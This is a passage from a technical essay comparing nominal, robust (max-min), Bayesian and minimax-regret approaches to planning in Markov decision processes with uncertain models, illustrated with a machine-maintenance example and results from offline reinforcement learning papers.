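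More data improves the planner's decisions, but the empirical forecast is a central estimate, so it is still too optimistic about half the time however accurate it becomes. After 100 tosses, the planner picks the wrong action only if at least 67 came up heads, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand samples, but the forecast is still too low 46 percent of the time. Subtracting 0.1 from the share of heads would give an average forecast of about 6.4, and the forecast would be at least the true cost of 6 in about 98 percent of samples. The planner would nearly always choose the same action as before.

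Ramani's comparison therefore concerns how far a planner can trust the predicted value. It does not show that the robust policy earns more. A planner who prefers the nominal policy but wants a reliable forecast can compute that policy's worst-case value and report it.

Ramani also considers deploying the policy in a system whose disturbances follow a different distribution from the one that produced the data. The bound on the loss then has one part that shrinks with the radius and another, proportional to the distance between the two distributions, that does not.

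### Axioms for max-min choice

A floor is useful to someone who must make a payment or keep a promise, but this alone doesn't explain why anyone should rank policies by their floors and ignore everything else. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a justification in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They consider preferences between "acts", which are plans whose payoff depends on the unknown state of the world. A mix of two acts gives, in each state, a lottery with known odds between their payoffs. They impose six axioms:

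- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mix of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- If f pays at least as well as g in every state of the world, f is at least as good as g.
- Mixing f and g in the same proportion with an act whose payoff is the same in every state does not change which of them is better (certainty independence).
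- If f and g are equally good, any mix of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
- At least one act is better than another.

They prove that a person satisfies all six exactly when some utility function and some set of probability distributions describe the person's choices, with each act ranked by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the acts are policies and the distributions come from the transition models in U, this lowest expected utility is the robust objective.

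Gilboa and Schmeidler depart from standard expected utility mainly in the fourth and fifth axioms. For example, a person might be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when a ball is drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of each. Tossing a fair coin to choose the color gives a one-half chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Standard theory requires the person to be indifferent between the coin toss and either bet, but Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the person to prefer the coin toss. If the person thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.3 for either bet and 0.5 for the coin toss.

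However, the axioms do not require caution. A set containing a single distribution satisfies them all, so a nominal planner who trusts P-hat completely also obeys them. The axioms also do not determine which distributions belong in the set, so someone who accepts them still needs a separate argument for using a wide set in a particular problem.

Critics usually object that max-min ignores how likely each model is. Suppose one plan returns 100 under every model in the set except one, where it returns 39, and another returns 40 under all of them. Max-min chooses the second plan whether the exceptional model has a probability of one half or one in a million. Defenders can reply that a planner who had trustworthy probabilities for the models would use them, and that planners already consider likelihood when deciding which models belong in the set. This is a good reply when the planner knows almost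 nothing beyond the limits of the set. It is weaker for the owner with four breakdowns in 400 periods, because those records are about 3.5 times as probable if p is 0.99 as they are if p is 0.98, and max-min ignores that difference once both values are in the set.

### Ties in the worst case

Robust planning ranks policies only by their worst-case performance, so many policies can tie for best even if one of them is better under every other model. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose among them.

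In one example, the first state pays nothing and the second pays 1 per step. One action moves from the first state to the second with probability x, and the other with probability 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case x is 0 and the system never leaves the first state, so every policy returns 0 and is therefore a robust policy. But if x is 0.25 and gamma is 0.9, always choosing the first action returns 2.9, and always choosing the second returns 4.5.

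Abate and colleagues say one policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every model in U and higher under at least one. A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that if U is rectangular, at least one policy is both robust and best-effort.

To find one, they first compute all the robust policies. If there are several, they keep those with the highest return under the most favorable model in U. If a tie remains, they compare how fast each policy's return rises as the model moves away from the worst case and, if necessary, how fast it falls as the model moves away from the best case.

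The planner uses the best case only to break ties between robust policies, but could use P-hat instead. If one robust policy has a higher return under P-hat than all the others, no policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would also have to be robust and do at least as well under P-hat.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids in which an agent tries to reach a goal but sometimes slips and stays in place. Each move came in two versions. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a range of chances with that fixed value as its maximum. The two versions perform equally well in the worst case, but the second is better otherwise. PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing MDPs, chose the better version in 21 to 90 percent of states, depending largely on which version the experimenters had listed first. Adding the best-case step raised this to 100 percent. The step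 roughly doubled the running time on small grids, from two seconds to four, and added about 11 percent on grids with 10,000 states.

The refinement doesn't lower the worst-case value, so a robust planner has little reason not to use it. But it helps only when policies tie exactly for the best worst-case value. With an estimate of 0.99 and a radius of 0.0052, continuing to run the machine has a worst-case value of 39.9, and retiring it has one of 40. The best-effort policy still retires the machine, although continuing would yield 50.3 if the estimate is right. Abate and colleagues leave policies with nearly the best worst-case value to future work.

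## The case for averaging over models and learning during use

A robust planner ignores how likely each model in the uncertainty set is. The nominal planner uses a single model and ignores how uncertain it is. A Bayesian planner keeps every candidate model and weights each one by how likely it is.

### Averaging the returns

Let b(P) be the probability that the planner assigns to model P. These probabilities together are the planner's belief, and the Bayesian objective is

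max over π of [ sum over P of b(P) J(π, P) ]

The Bayesian policy is the one that attains this maximum. If the belief covers only models in U, the average return of any policy is at least its worst-case return. But the average is only a forecast, so the actual return can be lower.

Suppose the owner puts probability q on p = 0.99 and the rest on p = 0.98, and must choose one plan and keep to it. Running the machine until it breaks has an average value of

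50.25 q + 33.56 (1 − q)

which exceeds 40 when q is above about 0.39. The records favor 0.99 by about 3.5 to 1, so an owner who began with equal probabilities would now have q at 0.78 and would value continuing at 46.5.

Averaging the machine's value over the models can lead to a different decision than planning with the averaged model. At q = 0.5, the average value is 41.9, but a machine with the average p of 0.985 is worth only 40.2. The average value is higher because raising p by 0.005 adds more value than lowering it by 0.005 removes. At q = 0.45, the average p is 0.9845, which gives a value of 39.5, so a planner using the averaged model retires the machine. The Bayesian planner keeps it because the average value of continuing is 41.1.

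### Learning during use

Running a system also produces data about it, and a policy that depends on the whole history can use them. After each transition, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on every model by the probability of that transition under the model, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes the belief part of the state. Its Bellman equation is

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + gamma × sum over s' of P_b(s' | s, a) V(s', b') ]

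P_b is the average of the candidate models' probabilities, weighted by the belief b, and b' is the updated belief after the move from s to s'. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) explains that the dynamics of this larger MDP are known even though P is not, so ordinary planning methods can in principle solve it. On average, the resulting policy can't do better than one planned with the true model.

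The update to b' also determines how much the planner experiments. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) emphasizes that a Bayesian policy accounts for how the belief will change after every future step, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such a policy reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future returns.

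The same update explains the gap between 41.9 and 40.2. In the first period the average p is 0.985. A machine that has survived 100 periods is more likely to have the higher p, which raises the average to about 0.987. A planner who fixes p at 0.985 ignores this increase.

With only one machine, learning never changes the plan. Each period it survives is evidence for the higher p, so an owner who was right to continue yesterday has even more reason to continue today, and a breakdown comes too late to act on. An owner of 100 machines that all share the same unknown p can do better. Let q be 0.3, so that the best fixed plan is to retire them all. Suppose the owner instead runs them for 10 periods and then retires the survivors if 14 or more have broken down. On average about 10 break down if p is 0.99 and 18 if it is 0.98, and this rule makes the right choice about nine times in ten in either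 case. The average return per machine is:

| Plan | If p is 0.98 | If p is 0.99 | Average at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire at once | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Run until it breaks | 33.6 | 50.3 | 38.6 |
| Run for 10 periods, then decide | 37.8 | 49.5 | 41.3 |

An owner who knew p from the start would average 43.1. The trial achieves a good part of the gain from knowing p, although nobody would choose it if they judged it by its worst case.

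### A Bayesian method against conservative ones

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests the Bayesian approach in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed set of past data without trying anything out before the policy goes into use. Most methods in this field are conservative, meaning they penalize actions that the data cover poorly. The paper shows that such methods correspond to robust MDPs or softened versions of them.

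The simplest test is a two-armed bandit, in which a program chooses between two slot machines 100 times. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and all the data come from that arm. A program with a large enough penalty for uncertainty pulls the known arm every time. The Bayesian program tries the other arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the penalized program if the other arm is inferior and much better if it is superior.

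Trying the untried arm is better on average if the planner considers every payout rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for it. One rule is to pull it ten times and keep it if it pays at least six times. Over 100 pulls, this rule collects 60 on average, compared with 50 from the known arm. The rule gives up no more than 5 on average, whatever the true rate.

For larger problems, Ni and colleagues built a program called NEUBAY. It fits 100 neural-network models to the data and treats them as equally likely. It trains the policy by repeatedly drawing one of the models and simulating a stretch of experience in it. The policy has a memory of everything so far in the run, so it can learn to behave differently depending on which model the system seems to follow. NEUBAY does not penalize the policy for uncertainty.

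Without a penalty, the main danger is overestimating value. A simulation of H steps ends with a guess at the value of everything afterwards, and the optimizer's curse tends to make this guess too high. The estimate multiplies the guess by gamma to the power H, which for a gamma of 0.99 is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Longer simulations therefore depend less on the guess, but they give model errors more time to build up. NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. Its simulations routinely ran for 64 to 512 steps, whereas most earlier methods used 1 to 20. When Ni and colleagues shortened the simulations with a stricter cutoff, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 data sets.

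They compared NEUBAY with published results on 33 data sets of simulated robot control. The average scores, with 100 at roughly an expert's level, were:

| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit object handling | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

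NEUBAY had a lower average on all four, although it set a new best score on 7 individual data sets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its results depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 data sets from poor policies, 5 of the 7 from fairly good policies with moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 from fairly good policies with narrow coverage. A conservative policy does well with this last kind of data by staying close to behavior that already works, while NEUBAY has to rely on models supported by little evidence.

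These scores compare whole programs, which differ in much more than how they handle uncertainty. Ni and colleagues also changed one feature of NEUBAY at a time. Adding a small penalty barely affected its D4RL average, while the largest penalty they tried reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4, but on one narrow data set a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The effect of removing the policy's memory, and with it the ability to learn during use, depended on the task. The D4RL average fell to 75.8, but the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. In the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory.

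Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by checking performance in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a planner who has only past data. They also prove that a Bayesian policy can outperform a robust one by a margin that depends on coverage, but they construct an example to prove it, so the theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

### If the prior is wrong

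The prior, which Nilim and El Ghaoui thought hard to supply, can be moderately wrong without doing much harm when there is plenty of data. After 400 periods with four breakdowns, the owner would retire the machine only if they had initially given p = 0.99 a probability below about 15 percent. But for the new bearing, the decision depends almost entirely on the prior, because 20 periods without a breakdown are only 1.2 times as probable at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.98.

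More data won't solve the problem if the true model has no weight. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A gambler can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The gambler considers only two models, in which the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.4. The 0.4 model fits the tosses better, so Bayes' rule eventually puts nearly all the weight on it. The gambler then bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

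Lanzani's remedy is an agent that also watches how well its best model fits. The agent gives each action the value

average over models m of min over p of [ expected payoff under p + R(p, m) / k ]

Here p is any distribution of outcomes, and R(p, m) is the relative entropy, which measures how quickly data drawn from p would show that m is wrong. k measures the agent's concern that all its models are wrong. When k is close to zero, the penalty for departing from m is so large that the minimizing p stays near m, and the agent maximizes expected payoff like an ordinary Bayesian. When k is very large, the agent considers almost any distribution and chooses as a max-min planner would.

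In Lanzani's model k changes with experience. The agent compares the probability of the observed outcomes under its best model with their probability under the best of a much wider class of distributions. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of observations, gives the average misfit. If the agent settles on an action whose outcomes none of its models describes exactly, its long-run attitude depends on how k responds:

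- If k becomes negligible compared with the average misfit, the agent maximizes expected payoff under its best-fitting models.
- If k grows without limit compared with the average misfit, the agent ends up with max-min over a very broad set of distributions.
- If k stays proportional to the average misfit, the agent settles on robust control, which uses the formula above with a moderate, constant k.

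If one of the models describes the outcomes of the chosen action exactly, and k goes to zero along with the misfit, the agent again ends up maximizing expected payoff. It may still be wrong about actions it no longer takes.

For the coin, the average misfit of the 0.4 model approaches 0.081. If k is the average misfit divided by a constant c, then k approaches 0.081/c. Under the formula, staying out is better than betting on tails when k is above 0.405, so the gambler stops losing if c is below 0.2. With a larger c, the gambler keeps betting on tails.

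Lanzani argues for the proportional rule because it can meet two requirements. First, the agent's long-run average payoff should be almost as high as the best payoff it could guarantee whatever happened. Second, when one of its models is nearly right, caution should barely lower its payoff compared with that of an ordinary Bayesian agent whose models include the truth. For any decision problem, some value of c meets both requirements, but the right value varies by problem. Rules under which k is always much smaller or much larger relative to the misfit fail one of the requirements in some problems.

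The agent may also never settle on one policy. In Lanzani's example of a central bank, a conservative policy produces outcomes that fit the bank's model well, so the bank worries less that the model is wrong and switches to an aggressive policy. The outcomes of that policy fit the model badly, so the bank worries more and switches back.

This supports a middle position for planners who doubt all their models, but Lanzani's setting is simpler than an MDP. Each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, and there is no state that an action could change. Lanzani also assumes that the agent considers only the immediate payoff, which rules out deliberate experiments like the trial of 100 machines.

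### If the problem is too hard to compute

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is much larger than the original, because almost every history leads to a different belief. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that the work of a full search grows as the number of states raised to the number of steps ahead. With 10 states, looking 10 steps ahead means considering about 10 billion sequences of states, not counting the choice of actions. The problem is still hard without learning. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, note that finding the fixed policy with the highest average return over several models is NP-hard. Rectangularity often lets robust planning avoid this difficulty.

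The usual response is to approximate. Su and Petrik's algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights on the models and improves the policy until no such step helps. The resulting policy may be only locally best, but the algorithm clearly outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks. For planners who want to learn during use, the 2012 paper on sample-based search introduced a method that simulates many possible futures. At the start of each simulation, the method draws one model from the current belief and keeps it throughout to avoid updating the belief at every simulated step. The survey reports that the result converges to the Bayesian policy as the number of simulations grows, and that the method beat several other approximations in simulated problems.

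*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It starts from a policy trained with a conservative method, then maintains an approximate belief about the dynamics during use and plans with it. On standard offline benchmarks, this improved the conservative policies, including when data were limited or the dynamics had changed. A planner can therefore benefit from learning during use without solving the full Bayesian problem or giving up caution at the start.

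### If learning costs too much

A planner may be unable to afford the losses it risks by learning during use. For the owner of 100 machines, the 10-period trial raises the average return from 4,000 to about 4,130. But there is a 70 percent chance that p is 0.98, and in that case the trial returns only about 3,780 on average. An owner who must raise 3,900 to repay a loan can be certain of doing so only by retiring nearly all the machines immediately.

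Defenders can answer that the Bayesian objective already includes the losses incurred while learning. If a trial could destroy the whole factory, that loss enters the average and the policy may avoid the trial. The policy also stops experimenting when the expected loss from another trial outweighs the expected benefit of the information, so in some MDPs the survey describes, a planner close to the Bayesian optimum never finds the truly best policy. For example, an owner of one machine with q at 0.2 retires it and never learns whether p was 0.99.

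But maximizing average return can mean accepting a small chance of a ruinous loss. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) keeps the Bayes-adaptive MDP but maximizes conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. These outcomes can result from bad luck or an unfavorable true model, so the planner still learns but avoids trials that could end very badly. Ni and colleagues also recommend restoring a penalty for uncertainty where safety is critical.

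## How to compare two formulations that are both wrong

Planning with the estimate gives the machine's owner a value of 50.3, and planning against the worst case gives 40. These numbers do not show that the nominal plan is better by 10.3, because each rests on a different assumption about p. The nominal value is the highest return any policy can reach if p is exactly 0.99. The robust value is the highest return the owner can be sure of if p lies anywhere between 0.98 and 1.00. Whenever U contains the estimate,

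max over π of [ min over Q in U of J(π, Q) ] ≤ max over π of J(π, P-hat)

so a planner who compared the two optimal values would never prefer the robust formulation in any problem. The robust value can also change when nothing about the machine does: it is 40.2 with a radius of 0.005 and 40 with a radius of 0.01. If both formulations are wrong, the owner may earn neither amount. It makes more sense to compare the two policies, using the same measure for both.

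### Four measures

Planners have at least four measures to choose from:

- the return under the true model, J(π, P)
- the worst-case return, which is the lowest J(π, Q) for any Q in U
- the regret, which is the return of the best policy for the true model minus J(π, P)
- the accuracy of the promised value, which is the gap between the planner's forecast and J(π, P)

They rank the two machine policies differently:

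| Measure | Continuing | Retiring | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return if p is 0.98 | 33.6 | 40 | Retiring |
| Return if p is 0.99 | 50.3 | 40 | Continuing |
| Return if p is 1.00 | 100 | 40 | Continuing |
| Worst-case return | 33.6 | 40 | Retiring |
| Largest regret | 6.4 | 60 | Continuing |
| Most the forecast can be too high | 16.7 | 0 | Retiring |

The return under the true model is what the owner will get, but computing it requires knowing p, so it is most useful in simulations, where the experimenter has chosen the true model. For any single true model, regret and return rank policies the same way, because the best achievable return is the same for every policy. The rankings also agree if the planner averages over models. They can differ only when the planner judges each policy by the worst model for that policy, as in the rows for worst-case return and largest regret.

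Comparing the two policies by worst-case return over the robust planner's uncertainty set, or by return under P-hat, is circular. The robust policy is optimal on the first measure and the nominal policy is optimal on the second, so choosing either measure determines the winner before the experiment is run.

Accuracy is not enough by itself either, since a forecast of zero would never disappoint the owner of this machine. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the highest forecast that keeps the chance of disappointment low, where disappointment means earning less than the forecast. They study long-run average reward using a single record of past operation, and prove that the worst case over a particular uncertainty set is the least conservative forecast whose chance of disappointment shrinks at a chosen exponential rate as data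 accumulate.

### Minimax regret

A planner can also choose the minimax-regret policy, the one whose largest regret over U is smallest. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) recommends it because max-min policies can perform poorly in most possible scenarios.

If the owner must choose between continuing and retiring, minimax regret favors continuing, which has a maximum regret of 6.4, compared with 60 for retiring. The regret of 60 occurs at p = 1.00, which the four breakdowns rule out for the fleet as a whole. If the upper limit were 0.995, the maximum regret of retiring would be 26.9, and the owner would still continue. If it were 0.988, the maximum would be 5.7, and the owner would retire the machine. So minimax regret depends on both ends of the range, whereas max-min depends only on the lower end.

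The owner can do slightly better by choosing at random. Continuing with probability 0.90 and otherwise retiring limits the expected regret to 6.0, whatever p is. An owner of 100 machines with the same p could get the same limit per machine by keeping 90 and retiring 10. Rigter and colleagues note that hedging against several models generally requires randomized policies.

The nominal policy has the smaller maximum regret here, but this isn't always true. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on 13 problems, each with a list of possible MDPs. One method averaged the MDPs on the list and planned with the result, much as a nominal planner would. Its maximum regret matched that of the best method in only two problems. In a taxi problem its maximum regret was 35.4, while the lowest possible was 12.5. The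 paper also proves that finding the single policy with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

A common objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the owner could also surrender the machine and sue its maker, which would bring 110 if p is 0.98 and 10 otherwise. Suing is a poor choice by this measure because it has a regret of 90 if p is 1.00. But it raises the best achievable return at p = 0.98 from 40 to 110. The largest regret is then 76.4 for continuing and 70 for retiring, so the owner would switch from continuing to retiring because of an option they would not choose. The ranking of continuing and retiring under max-min would not change.

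### Two bounds on regret

A planner can't compute regret without the true model, but can work out which errors produce it. Let π* be the optimal policy for the true model and π_N the nominal policy. The regret of π_N is J(π*, P) − J(π_N, P), which equals

[ J(π*, P) − J(π*, P-hat) ] + [ J(π*, P-hat) − J(π_N, P-hat) ] + [ J(π_N, P-hat) − J(π_N, P) ]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_N is the best policy under P-hat. Leaving it out gives

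regret of π_N ≤ [ J(π*, P) − J(π*, P-hat) ] + [ J(π_N, P-hat) − J(π_N, P) ]

The nominal policy's regret is at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues the optimal policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the nominal policy.

For the robust policy π_R, let F(π) be the floor of a policy, meaning its lowest return over U. The regret of π_R equals

[ J(π*, P) − F(π*) ] + [ F(π*) − F(π_R) ] + [ F(π_R) − J(π_R, P) ]

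The middle bracket is never positive, because π_R has the highest floor. If P is in U, the last bracket is never positive either, because no return is below its floor. This leaves

regret of π_R ≤ J(π*, P) − F(π*)

If P is outside U, the last bracket can be positive, and the bound becomes

regret of π_R ≤ [ J(π*, P) − F(π*) ] + [ F(π_R) − J(π_R, P) ]

The added term is how far the robust policy's value falls below the lower bound it was meant to guarantee. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) uses the same three-part split to analyze cautious decision rules.

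With an estimate of 0.99 and a radius of 0.01, the bounds for the machine are:

| True p | Regret of the nominal policy | Its bound | Regret of the robust policy | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6.4 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 66.4 |

At p = 1.00 the estimate undervalues continuing by 49.7, but the nominal bound is still zero because continuing is both the optimal and the nominal policy, so the underestimate and the overestimate cancel. For a case where the true model is outside U, take a radius of 0.005 and a true p of 0.98. The robust policy continues and earns 33.6, which is 6.7 below its worst-case value over U of 40.2. The optimal policy is to retire, which is worth 40 under every model, so the bound consists entirely of that 6.7 shortfall. The actual regret is 6.4.

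When the uncertainty set U contains the true transition model, the robust bound depends only on the error for the optimal policy. The nominal bound also depends on the error for the nominal policy, which the planner can't identify before seeing the data. A guarantee made in advance for the nominal policy must therefore cover every policy the planner might overvalue.

Suppose the owner can fit the old brand of bearing, which has four breakdowns in 400 periods and a true p of 0.99, or any of 30 untried brands, each with a record of 20 periods and a true p of 0.86. About 78 percent of the time, at least one untried brand will have a perfect record. The nominal planner then fits that brand and earns 6.7 instead of 50.3, even though the estimate for the best policy was exactly right. A robust planner who allows for the short records sets a lower limit of about 0.86 or less even for a brand with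 a perfect record, so none of the untried brands looks attractive. This planner's lower limit for the old brand is 0.98, which leads the planner to retire the machine, with a regret of 10.3.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove general versions of these bounds. They also show that the data need not describe the optimal policy well if they describe some other good policy well. For any policy π, if P is in U,

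regret of π_R ≤ [ J(π*, P) − J(π, P) ] + [ J(π, P) − F(π) ]

A robust planner therefore needs good data on just one reasonably good policy. Buckman and colleagues argue that nominal planning will often do nearly as badly as its bound allows, because most real problems have a few good policies, many bad ones and too little data to evaluate most of them. This plausibly describes records from past operation, but not the simulator that Agarwal and colleagues studied, which supplies the same number of samples for every action.

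Buckman and colleagues also consider partial caution, in which the planner subtracts a fraction α of the uncertainty. Their bound never gets worse as α rises, because raising α shifts weight from the most uncertain policy to one that is no more uncertain. But they say the best α generally lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can't find it by minimizing the bound.

### Which rule is best for a fixed set of data

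A better bound does not prove that the robust policy has lower regret. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined this in the simplest setting, a batch bandit. The planner has a fixed record of payouts from k slot-machine arms, with n_i pulls of arm i, and must choose one arm without any further trials. Xiao and colleagues compare rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

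average payout of arm i + α / √n_i

A greedy rule sets α to zero, which corresponds to nominal planning. A pessimistic rule makes α negative, which penalizes arms with few pulls and corresponds to robust planning. An optimistic rule makes α positive, which favors arms with few pulls.

All three rules are provably minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too far from zero. Each rule's worst-case regret is roughly proportional to 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm, and no rule can have a substantially lower worst-case regret. If the arms' true averages lie between 0 and 1 and the least-tried arm has only four pulls, 1/√n_min is 0.5, however much data there is on the others. The pessimistic rule can go wrong when that arm is good, the optimistic rule when it is bad, and the greedy rule in either case if the four payouts are misleading.

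The rules differ more in individual problems. The upper bounds of Xiao and colleagues imply that the pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has many pulls, and that the optimistic rule does well if there is a good arm and every arm worse than it has many pulls. The greedy rule's bound is small only if both conditions hold. In simulations with 100 arms, the pessimistic rule did best when most pulls came from the best or tenth-best arm, and the optimistic rule did best when the good arms had hardly any pulls.

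With two arms, pessimism and optimism each did better in half of the simulated problems. As the number of arms grew, pessimism's share rose quickly. Xiao and colleagues explain this by supposing that a random subset of the arms has plenty of data and every other arm has been pulled once. Optimism then has the better bound only if the arms with plenty of data are exactly the worst ones. If five of ten arms have plenty of data, the chance of that is 1 in 252.

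They also prove that no rule is nearly best in every problem. For any rule, there is a problem in which some other minimax-optimal rule has a regret smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. But the regrets in their proof are tiny. Suppose two arms have 50 pulls each, their true averages differ by 1, and individual payouts have a standard deviation of 1. The greedy rule picks the worse arm about 3 times in 10 million. A rule that happened to add 0.14 to the better arm's average would make that mistake about 50 times less often. The theorem therefore doesn't show that choosing the wrong rule adds much regret.

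Pessimism does perform best under a weighted criterion. Xiao and colleagues divide the regret in each problem by the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best arm's average payout if told which arm it is. The pessimistic rule keeps this ratio below a slowly growing logarithmic factor, while the ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed that factor by any amount. The weighting suits a planner whose data come from competent past decisions, because those decisions will have chosen the best arm often. If past operators rarely tried the best arm, the estimation error is large, and dividing by it makes a large regret look acceptable. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) interprets these results to mean that pessimism may have no special role in offline decisions in general, though it remains effective for guarantees relative to a chosen comparison policy.

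Part of this also applies to MDPs. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one decision, so no method can be nearly best in all MDPs either. The two regret bounds also hold for MDPs, because their derivation doesn't depend on how the returns arise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys guarantees for MDPs and distinguishes those that need data covering all policies from those that need data covering a single good policy, which is also how the two bounds differ.

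The bandit simulations are a weaker guide. Each arm of a bandit has its own data, whereas MDP policies that agree in most states share most of theirs, so their errors are related. An MDP with 10 states and 3 actions has 59,049 policies that pick a fixed action in each state, but this may favor pessimism less than the same number of bandit arms would. Errors in an MDP can also build up over many steps. The bandit results don't contradict Lam's theorem in favor of the nominal policy, because the theorem concerns smooth decisions and plentiful data, while pessimism does better in the simulations because some arms have hardly any data.

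### The frontier between nominal and worst-case return

A planner who cares about both the estimate and the worst case does not have to choose one measure. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give each policy two scores, its return under the estimate and its worst-case return, and look for policies that maximize

λ J(π, P-hat) + (1 − λ) F(π)

Here λ ranges from 0, which gives the robust objective, to 1, which gives the nominal one. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy is better on one score without being worse on the other. These policies form a frontier, and the planner can look at all of it before deciding how much nominal return to give up for a higher worst-case return.

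For the machine, continuing scores 50.3 at p = 0.99 and 33.6 in the worst case, and retiring scores 40 in both. The weighted sum favors continuing when λ is above about 0.39. The Bayesian owner continued when the probability of p = 0.99 was above the same threshold. The thresholds match because p = 0.98 is the worst case for both policies, so the weighted sum averages over the same two models the owner considered. In most problems the worst model depends on the policy, so a fixed λ does not correspond to a fixed belief.

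If only the rewards are uncertain, and each state's rewards vary independently, Xu and Mannor can compute the whole frontier with linear programming. They try this on a maintenance problem in which a machine wears out in stages and the planner decides when to replace it. Running costs rise with wear and so does the uncertainty about them. The two ends of the frontier are:

| Policy | Cost under the estimate | Worst-case cost |
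|---|---|---|
| Nominal (λ = 1) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Robust (λ = 0) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

The robust policy costs 12 percent more if the estimate is right, and the nominal policy costs 14 percent more in the worst case. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses Bertsimas and Sim's term "price of robustness" for the performance a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario. In Xu and Mannor's example this price is 1.97, and for the owner who retires the original machine it is 10.3. Policies in between offer compromises that neither formulation would produce.

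The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the best action in a state can then depend on how the system got there. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example. A system moves with equal chance to state A or state B. From B it always goes on to state C. From A it goes to a reward of 10 under the estimate, but to C in the worst case. In C the planner can take a sure 5 or choose a risky action that brings 8 under the estimate and 4 in the worst case. With λ at one half, the two scores count equally. If the system reached C through B, the risky action is better, since it totals 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10 for the sure reward. If it came through A, the estimate must be wrong, since under the estimate A never leads to C. Only the worst case then matters, so the sure reward is better, with 5 against 4 for the risky action.

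The best action in C thus depends on how the system got there, even though the current state contains all the information relevant to future rewards under either model. A planner therefore cannot solve the problem one state at a time with a Bellman equation, and Xu and Mannor conclude that finding the best compromise is intractable in general.

### Regret against an existing policy

Many planners already have a policy in use and want to know whether to replace it. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare each candidate with the existing policy, π_B, under the same model and then take the worst case of the difference:

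max over π of [ min over Q in U of ( J(π, Q) − J(π_B, Q) ) ]

Keeping π_B gives a difference of zero, so the maximum is never negative. If the true model is in U, the chosen policy therefore does at least as well as π_B.

A simpler test would accept a new policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the best-case return of the existing policy. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 1 more than the existing one in a state that the planner understands well. Both policies then go through a poorly understood state that adds either 10 or −10. The new policy returns 11 or −9, and the existing one returns 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it returns 1 more than the existing one under both models.

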